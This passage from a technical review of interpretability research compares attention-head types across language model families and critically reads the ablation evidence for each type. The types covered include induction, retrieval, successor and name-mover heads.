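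None of these studies covers gpt-oss. In that model, only the 18 layers without a sliding window could contain heads that attend directly to tokens far back in the context.

Induction heads are easy to miss in ordinary text. The Gemma survey ranked 208 heads by how much their behaviour varied between occurrences of a word in generic text, and the strongest induction head came 203rd. That head becomes active only when a sequence repeats. A comparison that uses short prompts without repetition, like most of the seed comparisons in the previous section, may therefore classify such a head by the attention pattern it shows when inactive.

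### What ablating induction heads costs

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning in small models without feed-forward blocks. They had no ablations of their largest models, and their evidence there was that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together.

Later ablations show that induction heads have a real effect, but its size varies between models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens the second time it appears. Removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of this gain. The paper attributes the small reductions in GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%) to other heads compensating.

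Part of the difference could be that five heads make up 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large, and a larger model may have many more heads that do the same job. Removing a connected group of 184 heads from GPT-2 large did eliminate the whole gain, but it also raised the prediction error on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. Removing random heads instead eliminated at least a fifth of the gain. So it isn't clear how much of the larger effect was specific to repetition.

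Bajaj and colleagues tested four families with a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by one word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability of the word that had come after it in the list. The instruct versions gave these results:

| Model | Top induction head removed | Top 100 removed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.30% | 1.42% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.417% | 0.018% | 96% |
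| Gemma 2 9B | 0.354% | 0.157% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.065% | 0.060% | 8% |

Removing random heads usually raised the probability instead. Llama's probability had almost no room to fall, since an even prediction over the list would give each word 0.2%. The low values aren't surprising, because one repeated word is a weak sign that a whole sequence will repeat. In a clearer task, where ten examples showed that the model should repeat a list of 14 letters, removing induction heads hurt Llama's and Qwen's performance more than removing random heads did. Mistral and Gemma didn't reliably learn that task.

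The average scores behind this ranking are a poor basis for comparing families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average over all heads was 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If taken literally, this means nearly every head puts about a third of its attention on the one correct token out of up to 2,000. That is hard to believe, because most heads in this family have a strong sink and only a few strong heads were found in other models. The ranking evidently contains some information, because ablating heads by rank had a different effect from ablating them at random.

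The effect of removing heads also depends on where in a text it is measured. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task demonstrated by examples in the prompt. Removing function-vector heads did more damage early in the text, but this effect then levelled off. The effect of removing induction heads kept growing, as one would expect, since they need earlier text to match, and in two of the models it eventually became larger.

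### Retrieval heads

A model answering a question about one sentence in a long document has to find that sentence and repeat part of it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test to identify heads that do this. They hid a short statement, the needle, in an unrelated text of up to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that only the needle answers.

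A head copies a token if, while the model generates it, the head gives its highest attention weight to that same token inside the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies seven of ten tokens scores 0.7. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and counted every head that averaged above 0.1 as a retrieval head.

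In versions of Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen1.5 and Yi (from the Chinese company 01.AI), 3% to 6% of heads qualified as retrieval heads. Between 45% and 73% of heads never copied a token. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the test to below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. With the retrieval heads masked, the models still wrote fluent answers, but they left out details or invented them. During invented answers, retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, as a head does when it contributes nothing to the output.

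Masking these heads also made Mistral worse at answering questions about news articles and at step-by-step reasoning, which requires it to refer back to the question. Masking had little effect when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

The definition of retrieval heads overlaps with that of induction heads. Once the model has repeated the first token of the needle, a perfect induction head will attend to each following token in turn. With a ten-token needle and no repetition elsewhere, it could score 0.9 without helping to find the needle. Some heads classified as retrieval heads may therefore be induction heads.

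#### More families, and a second detector

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) extended the test to newer models with a simpler score, which measures how often a head's highest attention weight falls on the needle when the answer is due. OLMo 2 is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | Heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 42 | 4.1% |
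| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1,024 | 87 | 8.5% |

Masking the retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% in OLMo 2, but only to 58% in Qwen2.5. Masking the same number of random heads did not change accuracy in either model.

These sets of heads depend on the detector. Bayram also scored heads by their attention to the needle while the model was writing the answer. Of the heads selected by either method, both selected only 47% in OLMo 2 and 22% in Qwen2.5, possibly because the simpler score favours heads that locate the needle, while the other favours heads that continue copying it. So although 4% to 9% of heads qualify in each family, the families may not have the same kinds of retrieval head in the same proportions.

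Bayram also examined how the heads work inside. These models encode position with RoPE, a method that rotates pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle proportional to the position. In Llama 2 the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Setting the slowest eighth of the entries to zero in about half of each model's retrieval heads reduced accuracy in every model tested:

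| Model | Loss in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 12.5 |

This is stronger evidence than a matching pattern, because it shows that retrieval heads in four families depend on the same part of their queries and keys. The sizes of the losses aren't comparable, as Bayram points out, because with the other detector Mistral and Qwen2.5 7B both lost all accuracy. The families' shared design is a natural explanation for this dependence. A head that must match a question with a fact thousands of tokens away gains little from entries that turn every few tokens, because their contribution changes with the exact distance.

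#### Fine-tuned versions keep their retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues found that the retrieval scores of all heads in base models correlated above 0.8 with those in versions trained further for longer texts, for chat, or as a mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token). Two later versions of Qwen3 30B, one for programming and one for reasoning, are also largely consistent with each other. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that both have few strong retrieval heads, nearly all in the second half of the layers.

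Between families, the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to different pretraining recipes. But head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so one would expect a low correlation even if two families had the same number and kinds of retrieval heads. The low correlation shows only that a list of Llama's retrieval heads is useless for finding Qwen's.

#### Do the same heads work at every token?

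Wu and colleagues found that the strongest retrieval heads in a version of Llama 2 7B, 12 in all, were active in every context they tried. Other retrieval heads responded only to some parts of the needle, the text to be retrieved. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this variation token by token in five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied the current token, but 238 different heads copied a token at least once.

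Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between the active heads and the 20 heads that score highest on average, dividing the number of heads in both sets by the number in either. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap was 0.35, and it fell to 0.124 when they used the top 100 instead. They conclude from this drop that even a broader fixed list leaves out most of the active heads.

Their numbers support the opposite conclusion. If all 13 active heads were among the top 100, the ratio would still be only 0.13, because the other 87 heads aren't active. A value of 0.124 means that the top 100 contain about 95% of the active heads, and even the 0.35 for the top 20 means that they contain roughly two thirds. Llama therefore seems to have a fairly stable pool of retrieval heads, about a tenth of the total, and to use a changing selection from it.

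Their ablation supports the part about selection. Masking the heads active at each step did far more damage than masking the same number of heads from the fixed list. The comparison somewhat favours the active heads, because the researchers chose them after a first pass had shown which heads pointed at the token to be copied.

*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses these heads as a target for training models on long texts.

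### Successor heads

An attention pattern can't reveal whether a head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" or copies "Monday" unchanged. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, therefore defined a type of head by what it writes. If $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $\text{MLP}_0$ the first feed-forward block and $W_U$ the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the head's direct effect on the next token is

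$$\text{MLP}_0(e_t)\,W_V W_O\,W_U$$

For "Monday", a head passes the test if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of a list of numbers, days, months, letters and similar words. The numbers from 1 to 200 make up about two thirds of the basic list, so a head could qualify on numbers alone, though Gould and colleagues also report results for each kind of sequence.

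"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads in the Wild" found successor heads, which map an item in a sequence to the next one, in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. In a closer study of Pythia-1.4B, the head used number features that different sequences share. A simple classifier trained to read the last digit from the vectors of numerals also gave the right position for 94 of 102 other words, such as 2 for "February". Replacing the "5" feature in the vector for "fifth" with the "7" feature made the head promote "eighth".

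Gould and colleagues then checked where this head attends in real text. About 38% of its contribution to better predictions came when it attended strongly to a word such as "second" and the next token was the successor, "third". The head also helped with acronyms, for example by attending to "Defense" before "OSD", so its type describes only part of what it does.

Gould and colleagues call their result evidence for weak universality. It goes beyond matching attention patterns, because heads from three model families perform the same operation on tokens, and several models have similar number features. However, they traced the operation in detail only in Pythia-1.4B.

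### Why the same types recur

Repetition is one of the easiest regularities in text for a model to exploit, because names, phrases and quotations often continue as they did before. Olsson and colleagues show this with the opening of *Harry Potter*. When induction heads formed, the model became much better at completing "Dursley" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" earlier in the text.

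A transformer also has few simple ways to use repetition in its input. An earlier layer has to add information about the preceding token to the key, so a previous-token head followed by an induction head is close to the shortest solution.

Experiments without natural language support this explanation. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained small models on an artificial task that requires finding a match and copying what follows it. Both Llama-style and GPT-2-style models developed previous-token heads and induction heads just as their error dropped. In one two-layer Llama-style run, no head had a notable score at step 120, but by step 200 the first layer contained previous-token heads and the second contained induction heads.

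The circuit changes predictably with the context available to the model. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The ones studied in *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) have both previous-token and next-token heads in their first layer, and removing either kind shifts predictions towards the other direction. All six models shared this organisation, though the numbers of the heads differed. Mamba uses short convolutions for induction instead.

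Models from different families share the mechanism of induction heads because they face the same problem with the same building blocks, which leaves few alternatives. We should expect less agreement on tasks that a transformer can solve in many ways. Working out who received an object, for example, combines several types of head, which leaves much more room for differences.

### Heads of no known type

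Previous-token, induction, retrieval and successor heads are a minority of attention heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports that, in three models with about a billion active parameters each, attention to the first token is the best-fitting pattern for 43% to 78% of heads. This label is weak evidence of a head's function, because the head may attend to the first token only when its trigger is absent.

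The published shares can't be added up to find how many heads remain unexplained, because the categories overlap and studies use different thresholds. Some heads are both induction and retrieval heads, a successor head can also handle acronyms, and a sink head may belong to any type. Xu counts a head as an induction head only if it gives the expected token at least 50 times as much attention as other positions, while other studies list the five highest scores.

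Searching for a known pattern biases the count in both directions. Ranking heads by score always produces a top five, even in a model without real induction heads. A head with an unfamiliar function will score low on every test and be labelled "other", however important it is. Research on Llama, Qwen and Gemma tends to reuse the tests that worked on earlier models, so it is much better at finding shared types than types unique to one family.

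The Gemma survey partly addresses this problem by ranking all 208 heads by how far their behaviour departs from what average attention would predict, without searching for a particular pattern. Four of the top fifteen were induction heads, the highest in third place, so the type stands out even when nobody looks for it. The other eleven, including the top two, were heads that the survey doesn't classify as induction heads.

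## Whether heads with the same pattern do the same work

Most studies identify a type of head by where it attends. This is not a reliable way to compare mechanisms, because heads can have the same pattern but do different work, or do the same work with different patterns.

### Different patterns with the same output

Suppose that a head reads "The cat sat down", and that the four tokens have the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Here are two possible sets of attention weights at "down":

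| | The | cat | sat | down | Weighted average of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Pattern 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The patterns give more weight to different words, and their cosine similarity is only 0.47. But the head passes on only the average, so which pattern it uses makes no difference to the rest of the model.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives exist whenever a text is long enough. Let $a$ be one row of an attention pattern and $V$ the matrix of value vectors. Adding $\tilde a$ to the row gives another valid row with the same output if

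$$\tilde a V = 0, \qquad \sum_s \tilde a_s = 0, \qquad a_s + \tilde a_s \ge 0 \text{ for every token } s$$

If each value vector has $d_v$ entries, the first two conditions give $d_v + 1$ equations. A row over $T$ tokens has $T$ weights, so at least $T - d_v - 1$ independent directions satisfy the equations. The softmax gives every token a weight above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions also meets the third condition. For a head with 64-dimensional values and a text of 2,048 tokens, the last row has at least 1,983 such directions.

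A head with a sharp pattern, such as a strong previous-token or induction head, is much harder to imitate with a different pattern than a head with broad attention. The sharp head puts nearly all its weight on one token, so a substantially different pattern has to move weight off that token, and some mixture of the other tokens' values then has to replace what the head read from it.

Brunner and colleagues also separated the part of each attention row that affects the output, which they call effective attention, from the part that doesn't. They tested this on BERT, an older model whose heads have 64-dimensional values. Effective and raw attention were identical for texts of up to 64 tokens, then became less correlated as length increased towards 128. BERT's middle layers attend strongly to the marker that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared from effective attention. Effective attention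 can include negative weights, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant meant to avoid them.

*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the reasonable condition that the head must be able to compute the alternative pattern from its queries and keys. This rules out most alternatives within one head. If the keys and values are fixed, a 64-dimensional query has 64 free numbers, and keeping the output unchanged imposes 64 equations, so there is generally no continuous range of solutions. But Gemma's keys differ from Llama's, so the condition still allows the two models to produce similar outputs through different patterns.

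### Two heads that attend to the same name

The opposite case, in which heads have the same pattern but opposite effects, occurs in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how this model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a drink to". It gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, by 3.56 on average. The researchers traced this to a circuit of 26 heads, which works roughly as follows:

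1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Both record where the name occurred before.
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this record and change the queries of later heads so that they avoid "John".
3. Name-mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

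The model has three main name movers. It also has two negative name movers, which attend to the names in the same way but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the difference by checking what each head writes. They took the vectors of many names after the first feed-forward block, multiplied them by a head's output-value matrix and turned the results into logits. For each name mover, the original name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% on the same test after the researchers flipped the sign of the matrix.

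One head of each kind is in layer 10, counting from 0, so depth doesn't distinguish them. Marginal attention wouldn't either, because it uses only the length of the vector a head writes. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads make the model less confident, which reduces its loss when it is wrong.

In the first step of the circuit, heads with different patterns do the same job. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads attend to different words, but both supply the position of the earlier "John". When the researchers altered this signal in the outputs of both groups, the model's preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads. The induction heads here help the model avoid a name, although they are best known for continuing repeated sequences. Knowing a head's type is therefore not enough to tell what it contributes to a particular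 task.

The circuit also shows why ablations can mislead. Removing all three name movers reduced the preference for "Mary" by only 5%, because other heads took over. A small drop after an ablation may mean either that the removed heads did nothing or that other heads compensated for them.

### Testing the same head types in three models

Xu tested whether heads with the same pattern matter equally in different models. The test covered Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 billion active parameters. OLMo and OLMoE have a Llama-style design and similar training data. The four tasks were:

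- names: the task above;
- greater-than: completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32;
- successor: continuing a list of days, months, ordinals or numbers;
- variable binding: completing text such as "Ada lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. Ada lives in".

For each task Xu decided which attention pattern a useful head should have, such as attending from the last token to the start year, and picked the five heads that fitted best. The table calls these "task heads". Xu also selected heads of general types, including previous-token heads, then replaced the output of each group with its average over the prompts. The table lists the most important groups in each model and the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

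| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task heads, −69 | Accuracy almost unchanged; task heads reduce the margin by 2.0 logits | Previous-token heads, −6; task heads, −5 |
| Successor | Task heads, −38; previous-token heads, −28 | Task heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58; task heads, −2 |
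| Variable binding | Task heads, +37; without sink heads, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32; task heads, −27 | Previous-token heads, −38; task heads, −9 |

The contrast is sharpest on the names task, where removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia but raised it by 6 in OLMo and by 26 in OLMoE. The ablation left Pythia's accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged, so it didn't damage the model across the board. The gain in OLMoE is less meaningful than it looks. OLMoE almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but in about 41% of prompts its top prediction isn't a name. The ablation may have raised accuracy just by making those other words less likely.

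In another example, variable binding, four of Pythia's five task heads are sink heads, which attend mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the cities. Removing any one of the five raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. All five of OLMo's task heads are also sink heads of this kind, but three of them help with the task and only one clearly hinders it. By excluding sink heads, Xu found a useful set of heads in Pythia, but the heads found the same way in OLMo had almost no effect.

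The successor test has a different problem, because the search didn't find the same pattern in all three models. The search was for heads that attend to the current item, but Pythia's best candidate puts 91% of its attention on the previous token and only 7% on the current one.

#### Comparison with random heads

Removing any five heads may do some damage. For most of the groups chosen by task, Xu therefore also removed an equal number of random heads from the same layers, repeating this with ten seeds. The average change for random heads and its standard deviation are in brackets:

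| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Greater-than task heads | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| Successor task heads | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

The successor results are much weaker than they appear. Pythia's loss of 38 points is only about 0.6 standard deviations from the average for random heads, and OLMo's loss of 81 points is 1.3 standard deviations from it. All five of OLMo's successor heads are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads is destructive.

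The remaining clear cases are name movers in OLMoE, S-inhibition heads in Pythia and OLMo, and greater-than heads in Pythia. Greater-than heads in OLMoE show a small effect. In six of the twelve cells, the main result comes from previous-token heads or variable binding, which the ten-seed control doesn't cover.

#### How different are the models?

On variable binding, previous-token heads come first in both OLMo and OLMoE, with losses of 32 and 38 points. This contradicts Xu's conclusion that no two of the twelve cells have the same main group of heads with a similar effect. Previous-token heads come first in five of the twelve cells, three of them in OLMoE. Xu suggests from this that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for many tasks, but one such model isn't enough to establish that.

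S-inhibition heads also matter for the names task in all three models. Removing them didn't lower OLMoE's accuracy, but it cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 logits to 0.95.

Pythia's name movers may also be more important than they seem. Removing them alone raised accuracy, and Xu infers that they only reflect an answer that earlier layers have computed. But removing them together with the S-inhibition heads reduced accuracy from 90% to 38%, a loss of 52 points, compared with 33 points from removing the S-inhibition heads alone. The two groups may partly compensate for each other's removal.

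The study is a single-author preprint, and none of its three models belongs to the Llama, Qwen, GPT or Gemma families. Xu also tried GPT-2 small and reports that it prefers the right name in only 57% of prompts. That is hard to reconcile with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured on very similar sentences, so at least this test needs checking. The paper acknowledges that Xu had only one training run of each model, so some of the differences could come from the random seed, which also affects which heads a model uses.

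The results are still good evidence against assuming that heads with the same pattern do the same job in different models. They are weaker evidence that the models solve the tasks by different methods.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and analysed the names task in most detail.

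In models of every size from 160 million parameters up, they found much the same steps as in GPT-2 small. To measure each step, they disrupted a group of heads only along its route to the next step, then divided the effect by that of disrupting all heads that could feed into the next step. This share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. It also stayed fairly stable once the circuit had formed.

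Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and had stopped acting as one by 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its function late in training just as a head in layer 11 took it over. The model's performance hardly changed. Training can therefore preserve an algorithm while moving its steps to other heads, so a poor match between individual heads doesn't show that two models compute differently.

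Pythia-160M doesn't use duplicate-token heads, although the larger models do. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of an earlier word that the model already expects, appear in both Pythia and GPT-2 small. They have the same pattern and basic operation in both, but opposite effects on the task. In GPT-2 small they lower the logit of the right name and make the answer worse, whereas in Pythia they lower the logit of the wrong name and improve it.

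Tigges and colleagues count name movers among the main contributors in Pythia, and Xu found that removing them from Pythia 1B does no harm. Both may be right, because the experiments measure different things:

| | Tigges and colleagues | Xu |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose name movers | By what the heads copy and how they affect the answer | By where the heads attend |
| What they disrupted | The heads' route to the next step | The heads' whole output |
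| What they compared the effect with | The effect of all heads that could feed the step | The model's normal accuracy |

Name movers could contribute most of the answer when the model runs normally, even if other heads can replace them. But Tigges and colleagues made a high share more likely by including only heads they had already found to affect the task.

Finding the steps of a GPT-2 circuit in Pythia is evidence of a shared algorithm, since different organisations trained the two families on different data. But evidence from within the GPT-2 family is more mixed. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affect the answer don't attend to either name.

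The comparison of sizes covers only Pythia, whose models share their training data and design. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, so the same algorithm can involve a different number of heads even within a family.

### How many heads a task needs

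Architecture may explain some differences between families. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares Pythia, in which every head has its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. It counts how many ablations it takes, starting with the highest-scoring heads, to cause 80% of the possible damage:

| Model | Names | Induction | Facts known to all sizes in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
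| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The paper concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in one or two heads, which would make large models easier to study than researchers usually assume.

The counts don't support this, because one ablation disables more heads in Qwen than in Pythia. Removing a set of values in Qwen disables every head that shares them, which is six heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two. The names task therefore takes six or seven heads in Qwen and two to five in Pythia. For induction, six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could disable up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Only the gap on facts is too large for this difference to explain, but Pythia-6.9B still lost 80% of its accuracy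 after just four ablations when the test included all the facts it knew.

The single decisive ablation in the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models is also in the first layer, where Xu found that removing random heads can be very destructive. In each model, the same set of shared values is decisive for both names and facts, which suggests that the set does general processing of the input that many tasks need. In the paper's control, removing a head from a middle layer did no damage, but that doesn't rule out a general effect of damaging the first layer. A better control would be to test whether the same ablation also ruins performance on unrelated tasks.

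The results also call for caution because the paper gives the number of ablations needed on facts for Qwen2.5-0.5B as one in its table and eight in its text. In addition, Pythia-1.4B's lead for the right name on the names task was only 0.41 logits, while Xu measured 4.00 in the slightly smaller Pythia 1B. Losing 80% of such a small lead is weak evidence of how the model normally solves the task.

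The two families also differ in training, so according to the paper, isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require otherwise identical models trained with and without it.

### Comparing languages within each model

Researchers can look for shared organisation without matching heads between models. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) did this for subject-verb agreement in 29 languages, using models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and BLOOM families. Of these languages, 24 change the verb to fit the subject, four don't in the cases tested, and English does so only for some subjects ("I walk" but "she walks").

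Each prompt named a verb, asked for its present tense and gave a pronoun. The researchers ran a model on two versions that differed only in the pronoun and therefore in the right ending. They then inserted one head's output from the first version into the second. If $\Delta$ is the logit of the first version's ending minus that of the second's, the head's score is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}{\Delta_{\text{first}} - \Delta_{\text{second}}}$$

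A score of 0 means the head's output changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the preference for the first ending. Scoring every head shows which heads matter for agreement in a given language.

Within each model, Gidi and colleagues correlated the maps of different languages. In all the model families, languages with verb agreement had clearly similar maps. Languages without it had maps less similar to these, though English came closer in the third-person singular, where its verbs do change. When two languages shared some of their 20 highest-scoring heads, those heads also tended to divide their attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in a similar way in both languages.

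The researchers compare two languages' maps directly within a model, where both languages use the same set of heads. Across models, they compare or average only the resulting similarities between languages, not the positions of heads, because head numbers don't correspond between models.

Llama, Qwen and Gemma thus all tend to reuse heads for the same grammatical job in different languages. They may share a common mechanism, but each model could also handle agreement in its own way and reuse that method for every language with verb agreement. The main comparison also ignores the sign of the scores, so two languages count as similar even if a head helps with the right ending in one and works against it in the other. The prompts look like exercises from a grammar book, and the researchers kept only those that the model completed correctly, so the heads might differ in ordinary sentences.

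### Attention as an explanation of predictions

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention explains a model's output. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that it often doesn't, partly because very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year that these alternative weights matter only if a trained model could produce them. Their dispute was about small text classifiers, but the proof by Brunner and colleagues and the condition added in 2021 address much the same question for transformers.

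Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested attention as an explanation in current model families. They averaged attention over all layers and heads, kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. If $s$ is the model's score for its original answer, the share of the prediction that survives is

$$\frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

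In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" lowers the score to 0.72, which preserves 79% of the original difference from the empty text. Replacing the other words instead of deleting them lowers the score to 0.61, which preserves only 39%.

Basu and Chakraborty then compared the chosen tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so 50% is no better than chance. Each cell gives the win rate for deletion, then for replacement:

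| Model | Short reviews | Long reviews | Logical inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5B) | 61 / 52 | 44 / 38 | 64 / 68 | 71 / 73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53 / 53 | 71 / 92 | 86 / 43 | 56 / 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 / 52 | 53 / 75 | 85 / 74 | 48 / 49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 / 60 | 95 / 96 | 77 / 78 | 62 / 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 / 56 | 84 / 90 | 71 / 68 | 52 / 43 |

The average over these five models is 66% for deletion and 64% for replacement. Attention is therefore a better guide than chance to which words a prediction depends on, but not a very good one. This fits the moderate correlation Maiorca and colleagues found between attention and influence.

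Qwen has the highest win rates overall, and GPT-2 does worse than chance on long reviews. The test is too sensitive to its set-up for these differences to establish that attention is more closely tied to predictions in some families than in others. On logical inference, for example, Llama 3.2 scores 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. When the prompt for short reviews was reworded, GPT-2's deletion score ranged from 43% to 73%, a wider gap than between any two models in that column.

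Averaging over all heads also mixes name movers with negative name movers, and working heads with sink heads. Even if the average has a low win rate, some individual heads may still attend to exactly the words that decide the answer. Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that they measured how predictions respond to changes in the text, which doesn't reveal the mechanism behind those predictions.
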